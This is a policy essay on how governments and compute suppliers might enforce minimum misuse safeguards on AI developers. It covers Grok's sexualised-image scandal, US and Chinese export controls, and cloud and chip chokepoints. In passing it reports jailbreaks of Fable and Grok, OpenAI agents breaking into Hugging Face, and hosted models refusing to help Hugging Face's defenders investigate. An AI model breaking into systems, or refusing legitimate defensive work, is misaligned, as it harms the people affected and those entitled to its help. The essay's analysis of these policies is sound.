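The clearest test of how fast governments can act against a lax developer involved sexualised images rather than weapons. In late December 2025 xAI, which owns the social network X, made it easy for X's users to edit photographs with Grok. Many used it to undress women in photographs, and some to sexualise children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

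| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India | Gave X 72 hours to report on what it had done |
| 5 and 12 January | UK | Ofcom contacted X, then opened a formal investigation |
| 8 and 26 January | EU | The Commission ordered X to keep its records on Grok, then opened formal proceedings |
| 9 January | xAI | Limited image requests on X to paying users |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
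| 14 and 16 January | California | The attorney general opened an investigation, then demanded that xAI stop |
| 14 January | xAI | Said Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing on X |
| 3 February | France | Prosecutors searched X's Paris offices |

xAI made its main change 12 days after India's demand. Several governments were pressing it at once, so it is hard to say which of them mattered most. The blocks were the quickest penalty, and Indonesia and Malaysia lifted them within a few weeks after X gave assurances. The formal investigations took longer to start and had not produced a fine by the end of February.

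The improvement was also partial. xAI blocked some kinds of image only where they were illegal, so people elsewhere got less protection. Reuters journalists who tested Grok after the change still got sexualised images in most attempts, even when they told it the person had not consented. In February, Britain also brought into force an offence of creating intimate images of adults without their consent.

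Regulators relied on laws about online safety, privacy and sexual images. SB 53 concerns disasters with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act against general-purpose models. Regulators also had unusually favourable conditions, because the images were public, xAI could change a hosted model within days, and it had customers and offices in the countries that objected. By contrast, help with a weapon or a break-in happens in private conversations, and Barton-Cooper's report of a weapons jailbreak had brought no comparable response from xAI.

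### American controls on models

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. It did not restrict published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, before companies had to comply.

The administration later chose a voluntary approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, has the National Security Agency use classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners with the government. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise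 compulsory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before exporting or transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the department backed the demand with a threat of criminal charges.

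The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models. But Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department tell a single company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department can do this privately and immediately, without the public consultation that a general rule normally requires.

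Lawyers questioned both the order's scope and its premise. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the second power covers only certain countries, yet the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Using a hosted model may not be an export, because the user receives the model's answers but not its weights. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

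The government could argue that access to a model amounts to a transfer of technology, because users can copy the model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak, because people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software, yet the rules do not count giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as an export. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) is somewhat more sympathetic. He thinks some of a model's answers, such as information needed to build hacking tools, might themselves count as controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters could keep those answers from foreign users.

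The two sides disagreed on this point. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had shown officials a jailbreak. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique mostly consisted of asking Fable to read some code and repair its flaws. It said the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

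On 26 June, Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). He wrote that he did so because Anthropic had promised to look for security risks in the models and address them, according to a letter cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). In the earlier letter, he had reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, as Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports. On 23 June, a customer had sued to overturn the order. Because the government lifted it a week later, the courts may never decide whether it was legal.

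The order showed that the US government can cut off a hosted American model within hours. But the government used this power on a developer whose safeguards were among the strongest in FAR.AI's tests the following month. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. Four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the department had judged every model, including open-weight ones, by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

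Export controls could not have done the same to an open-weight model. American export rules generally do not apply to technology that is already public, and they may not cover a Chinese company's model at all. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls still work at chokepoints, even though developers lose control of weights they have published.

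The government has also used informal pressure. It asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed but said this should not become the long-term default. Anthropic said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set by law. Such a process could apply the same test to Anthropic and xAI. The June order gave no criteria that another developer could have used to check its own model.

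### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to their list of exports that are banned or need a licence. The proposal, described in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), would ban the export of AI technology that writes malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, if the technology passes certain technical thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Tools that use AI to find software flaws would only need a licence, because defenders use them too.

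Companies would also need a licence to export the weights, source code or design of a leading model. A model would qualify if it met any of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights).
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain respects, such as performance, usage or safety.

ChinaTalk found that only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had reached two trillion parameters, but expected several other companies' next models to reach that size. A developer could avoid the parameter condition by building a slightly smaller model. The ranking condition is broader but vaguer, because the draft names no ranking body and existing ones often disagree.

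China's proposed controls on AI technology exports would have a limited effect on misuse. The commerce ministry said they would stop non-state and malicious actors from obtaining dangerous technology, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, but they would not cover foreigners who use a restricted model through its Chinese developer's online service. They would therefore not have stopped a foreign hacker from using DeepSeek's service. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and companies publishing a leading model's weights could get an automatic licence. The draft does not make clear how the ban on hacking tools would apply to a tool being published for the first time.

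According to ChinaTalk, the exemption also gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Other companies, including Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba, have become more cautious. These three reduced their newest models' hacking abilities. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees such abilities as strategic assets, which could lead it to keep them for its own use rather than prevent their misuse.

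The consultation closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still described the controls as a proposal. One part has been binding since 16 October, requiring companies to register with the commerce ministry before they sell or license any of the listed technologies abroad or transfer control of them to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form also includes questions about exports made without a contract, which could include publishing weights.

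### Are the United States and China moving in the same direction?

The American and Chinese governments now both cite security as a reason to keep advanced hacking ability from foreign rivals. The American order restricted access to hosted models, whereas the Chinese draft would exempt hosted access and require licences for weights, with an easy route for publishers. Neither country's rules would stop a foreign attacker whom Anthropic refused from using DeepSeek's service or downloading Kimi K3.

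Neither approach would protect people from domestic attackers. Lutnick's order applied to foreign persons, so it did not cover American criminals, and China's draft does not restrict a hacker in Shanghai who uses a Chinese model. Export controls can make it harder for some foreigners to get models, but a minimum standard for misuse safeguards would have to cover domestic users too.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. Before they met again at a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* listed attacks on infrastructure and help with bioweapons among the risks that concern both countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. A shared test could help reduce misuse by giving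 both countries a way to recognise a dangerous model.

The best-known result of the November meeting concerned military decisions made using AI. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in them, although no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Misuse has therefore been on the agenda, but the publicly reported agreements do not require either country's developers to strengthen their safeguards. Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

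## Can control of chips and cloud services enforce a minimum?

A developer can fall outside a law because of where it is based, how little computation it uses or how little it earns, but it still needs computing power. A few companies design the most advanced chips, and many developers rent these chips from cloud companies. These suppliers, and the governments that regulate them, might be able to demand safeguards from developers that the law does not cover. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but "only at the right chokepoints".

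Developers need computing power to train a model, companies need it to offer the model to customers, and anyone who downloads the weights needs it to run the model.

| | Who controls the computing power | What they could require | How they could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Chip makers, cloud companies and the governments that license exports | An identity check, a report of any very large training run, and misuse tests before release | Bills show how much computation a customer has used |
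| Offering a model as a service | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | A passed safety test, filters and customer checks | Anyone with an account can test the service |
| Running a downloaded copy | Whoever owns or rents out the chips | An identity check on a rented machine, and almost nothing on a private one | Rarely, because the use looks like ordinary computing |

### Checking the largest customers

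Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make cloud companies verify customers who use very large amounts of computation. Microsoft had already suggested something similar.

The checks would apply above a threshold, which the government would set in total operations. Cloud companies can work out a customer's total from the chip-hours they bill, without looking at the customer's data. For example, 10,000 chips rented for 90 days, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Cloud companies would also have to keep records, watch for fraud and report customers who matched a high-risk profile.

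Egan and Heim prefer this to limits on chip sales alone, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while a seller can't take back an exported chip. They want the government to review the threshold regularly, since developers keep finding ways to train with less computation. Cloud companies would also have to cooperate, or a customer could hide a large training run by splitting it among several of them.

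The government would learn from such checks who is training powerful models, but not how well those models are guarded. To enforce a minimum, it would have to add a condition, for example that the customer submit the finished model for misuse tests or lose its access. Egan and Heim mention a similar idea from Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection. He wanted the United States to limit sales of its most advanced chips to buyers that agreed to minimum standards.

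The Commerce Department took up part of the cloud proposal in January 2024. Its draft rule would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule did not cover American customers. The department had not finished it when President Biden left office a year later, and does not appear to have finished it since. In November 2026 the department instead put much of the burden on companies that export chips.

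### Chips sold to China and rented elsewhere

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, relaxed this policy slightly in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy for certain sales from presuming refusal to reviewing each case.

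Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* explains that a chip qualifies only if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000. TPP is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The Federal Register text adds that a seller may ship to China no more than half as many of these chips as it ships to US customers. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to stop prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

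Chinese companies could also rent the use of chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers. A 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not specify whether renting counted.

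BIS addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China or other restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Data centres that already give such access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence of their own. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the exporter has to resolve this before shipping. The rule makes exporters supervise data centres, much as card networks make banks supervise shops.

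The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 570 chips at the 21,000 TPP limit, or 71 servers of eight chips each. With 16-bit numbers, that is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Running at that speed for 90 days would use 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is Epoch AI's estimate for training Kimi K2.5. Real training runs reach only part of the theoretical speed, so this would take two or three times as long. A Chinese developer that stayed just under the threshold could still train a model like K2.5 in well under a year, but would struggle to train a much larger one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) nevertheless calls the threshold "notably low", because the Biden administration's abandoned rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

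The rule is also meant to stop customers from hiding behind intermediaries. It counts the combined capacity of data centres that work together, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule covers customers who train or provide models for a restricted company. Most chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

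BIS's power to do all this is doubtful. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover sales of computing capacity. BIS had also supported the remote access bill that the House passed in January, which has not become law. BIS now claims that the 2023 rule barred such rentals all along. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about past rentals "contestable".

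Even if the rule survives, it selects customers by nationality rather than by how carefully they guard their models. It does not appear to require misuse tests or filters. But BIS decides each application separately, and its January policy shows that it can attach conditions to a sale. It could, for example, license a Chinese developer to keep renting chips in Malaysia if the developer agreed to have its models tested before publishing them. This would be the most direct way to turn a chip control into a minimum for safeguards, though the Chinese government might forbid its companies to accept such terms.

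### What it takes to run a copy

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but running one takes far fewer. The chips that run a model need enough memory to hold its parameters. One trillion parameters stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each take up 500 gigabytes. A common type of server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 in total, so a model of that size fits on one server with some room left for the text it is processing. Three trillion parameters take up 1,500 gigabytes and need three servers.

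Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), so it would also need about three servers. Servers with newer chips hold more, so two might be enough.

Cloud companies rented out 80-gigabyte chips for roughly $2 to $4 an hour in 2025, though prices have probably changed since.

| Model size | Servers | Cost per hour | Cost of a 40-hour week |
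|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 1 | $24 | $960 |
| 3 trillion parameters | 3 | $72 | $2,880 |

A criminal gang could afford this, and so could some individuals. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-funded attackers, but these figures suggest that skill is a bigger obstacle than money, at least for someone who wants to run a model without retraining it.

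Such a user would fall below any threshold designed to catch training runs. If their chips are below the 21,000 limit, three servers have at most 504,000 TPP, about 4% of the November rule's threshold. At the speed assumed earlier, they would take 33 years to reach 10²⁵ operations. The November rule also applies only to companies from restricted countries, so it would not cover an American or a Nigerian attacker.

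A cloud company could check everyone who rents even one server, but many of them would be ordinary businesses. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a survey by the startup investor Y Combinator in which nearly half of the founders who replied used open-weight models in their products.

Suppose a cloud company has 20,000 customers renting between one and three servers, and ten of them are attackers. A screening method that caught 90% of attackers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest customers would flag nine attackers and about 200 honest customers. Staff could investigate about 209 accounts, but these error rates are probably optimistic because the company sees how many chips a customer uses and how much data goes in and out, but not normally the questions customers type into a model on a rented machine. Attacks on other networks might show up in the traffic,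 but questions about growing a virus would not.

Identity checks would still deter some people and give the police a name to investigate after an attack, but they would not affect people who run models on their own computers. Gomes notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already run compressed versions of open-weight models on ordinary consumer hardware. These models are mostly much smaller than K3, but running them involves no cloud company that could check the user's identity.

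### xAI and other developers with their own data centres

Cloud checks work on developers that rent their computing power. xAI trains Grok in its own data centres, so no cloud company could threaten to cut it off. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies using their own chips might keep the same records as cloud companies, but they leave the details for later research.

Export controls don't help either, because they don't apply when an American company buys American chips for use in the United States. A chip maker could refuse to sell to xAI until its safeguards improved, but it would lose a very large customer, and xAI could keep using the chips it already had.

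Suppliers further along the chain, such as cloud companies that resell models, might have more influence. Microsoft began selling access to Grok through its cloud in 2025 and could require each new version to pass a safety test. If xAI refused, it would lose some business from Microsoft's customers, but an attacker could still use Grok on xAI's own website or on X.

Governments have better ways to enforce minimum safeguards at a company like xAI than controlling its chips. The company is already subject to European and American law, so if those laws set a minimum, regulators could enforce it directly.

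### A Chinese developer with Chinese chips

American control over chips is strongest where a Chinese developer depends on American technology. A company that trains in China on chips from a Chinese maker such as Huawei doesn't need an American exporter or a data centre operator in Malaysia, so neither can set conditions for it. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips without its permission might break American export rules, but it would struggle to enforce this inside China.

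The United States and its allies still have influence over how many chips China can make. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that 89% of the value added in chipmaking equipment in 2024 came from the United States (41%), Europe (24%) and Japan (24%). Restricting this equipment can slow the growth of China's chip supply, but it affects all Chinese developers alike, including Tencent and Moonshot, which reduced their newest models' hacking abilities. Because developers don't get more chips for improving their safeguards, the restriction gives them no reason to do so.

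Fewer chips would probably lengthen the open-weight lag, which would give defenders more time. But a shortage can also give a developer a reason to publish its model's weights, because other companies can then serve the customers it cannot, as happened with Kimi K3. A developer with enough chips to serve all its customers might find it easier to offer its best model only as a hosted service.

Beijing could set a minimum standard for misuse safeguards at Chinese developers, since it regulates them and Chinese chip makers. Its draft export controls would give it a say over the largest models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a sign that Beijing can stop the outflow of open models, although it is not doing so now.

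### Hosting companies as gatekeepers

Open-weight developers rely on other companies to reach most of their users. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run the models for customers, and libraries such as Hugging Face distribute the weights. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models.

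A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can apply most of the safeguards available to a developer that hosts its own model. It can put filters around the model, check customers and close accounts, so it could also require the whole service to pass a jailbreak test such as FAR.AI's before listing it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on AI, agrees that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act.

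A library has less control because its users download the weights. *Responsibility follows control*, on the blog dri.es, says a library does control the information it shows about a model's origin, the security checks it runs on uploaded files, and any limits on who can download them. The security checks look for malicious code hidden in a file and don't test whether the model can help someone build a weapon. Help Net Security reports that F5 Labs warns against treating the checks as a guarantee even against malicious code.

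Before distributing a very capable model, a library could ask for a worst-case test of the model with its refusals removed, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. It would not need to test every file. Hugging Face hosted more than two million models by 2025, but many are altered versions of a few originals, and Alibaba's Qwen family alone is the basis of about 40% of new ones. If the original is safe without its refusals, a copy changed only by removing them is safe too. Only copies with substantial extra training on dangerous material would need their own test.

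If Amazon, Microsoft and Hugging Face refused to list a model, a determined attacker could still get it, because the developer could put the weights on its own website or in a Chinese model library, and anyone could share them from there. But the developer would lose ordinary users, who are a large part of why companies publish weights. The hosts could therefore influence a developer before it published, when it can still remove dangerous abilities or offer the model only as a hosted service. This only works if most of the large hosts set the same requirement, since a developer turned away by one could go to another.

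Governments could make the requirement compulsory. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory safety reviews mean little unless models that fail them are banned. It quotes the journalist Tony Peng's reply that weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. Peng is probably right that a ban would not stop attackers, but it would shrink the developer's market, and the threat of that could affect what the developer chose to publish.

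The Trump administration has reportedly considered a cruder version. An essay in Lawfare describes a possible executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and a plan to put Moonshot on the Entity List, which would restrict its trade with the United States. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models. A rule based on nationality would restrict a Chinese model even if its developer had removed its hacking skills, and would allow a badly guarded European one, whereas a required test would hold both to the same standard.

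Strict hosts can also block people who have good reasons to use a model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the hosted models that Hugging Face tried to use for its investigation refused to help, according to the Atlantic Council. The company ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems instead. Hosts would need a quick way to grant access in such emergencies, or defenders would have to keep copies of unrestricted models ready.

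### Objections to using the chip supply

Any fixed threshold for computation becomes less useful as AI gets cheaper. Gomes cites Stanford University's finding that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Research by Epoch AI, which he also cites, found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of ability. A control on computing power can therefore delay access to a new ability, but not for long. Lowering the threshold every year would work for a while, but would gradually bring universities, small companies and eventually hobbyists under rules written for a dozen developers.

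No one can recall the chips already sold. For training, this problem shrinks with time, because frontier models need ever more computation and old chips provide a falling share of it. It doesn't shrink for running copies of a model, because Nvidia has sold 80-gigabyte chips since 2020 and a few dozen of them are enough to run K3.

New chips could come with controls built in. In April 2026 Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* described the Chip Security Act, a bill then before Congress that would require companies to verify where their exported chips are. Gomes favours going further, with chips that keep a verifiable record of what they run and limit large jobs that they can't verify. He acknowledges that older hardware and civil liberties pose problems. A limit on large jobs would also not stop an attacker who needs only three servers.

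Egan and Heim think their scheme would not reduce customers' privacy, because cloud companies already know how much computation each one uses. That is true of counting operations, but catching someone who asks a rented copy of K3 about nerve agents would require the cloud company to read what happens on its customers' machines. Hospitals, banks and law firms put confidential files on those machines on the understanding that nobody will read them. It seems sensible for cloud companies to count computation for the largest customers, verify the identity of smaller ones, and read the contents of machines only under a court order.

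The power to cut off computing could also do great harm if a government used it to punish a critic or win a trade dispute. In June, the US government made Anthropic restrict its models through an unpublished letter. Days later, according to National Law Review, President Macron told the G7 summit that an American government able to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt both the economies that depend on American AI and the companies that sell it. Mayer Brown notes that if the government can regulate remote access under existing law, it could extend its control to many activities that export rules have not covered before. Published criteria, a chance to fix the problem and a quick appeal to a court would make such abuse harder. An emergency order could also expire after a few weeks unless a judge renewed it.

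Customers may also look for suppliers that no foreign government can cut off. According to an article in Lawfare, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a new model as free from the risk of export controls, and even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate". Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that a complete ban on renting chips to China would push it to develop its own supply. The essay in Just Security concludes that export controls can buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

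Building a rival chip industry takes many years, so the United States and its allies will probably keep much of their influence for some time. How long it lasts depends partly on how they use it. A developer that can keep its American chips by passing a published test has less reason to switch suppliers than one that will lose them regardless.
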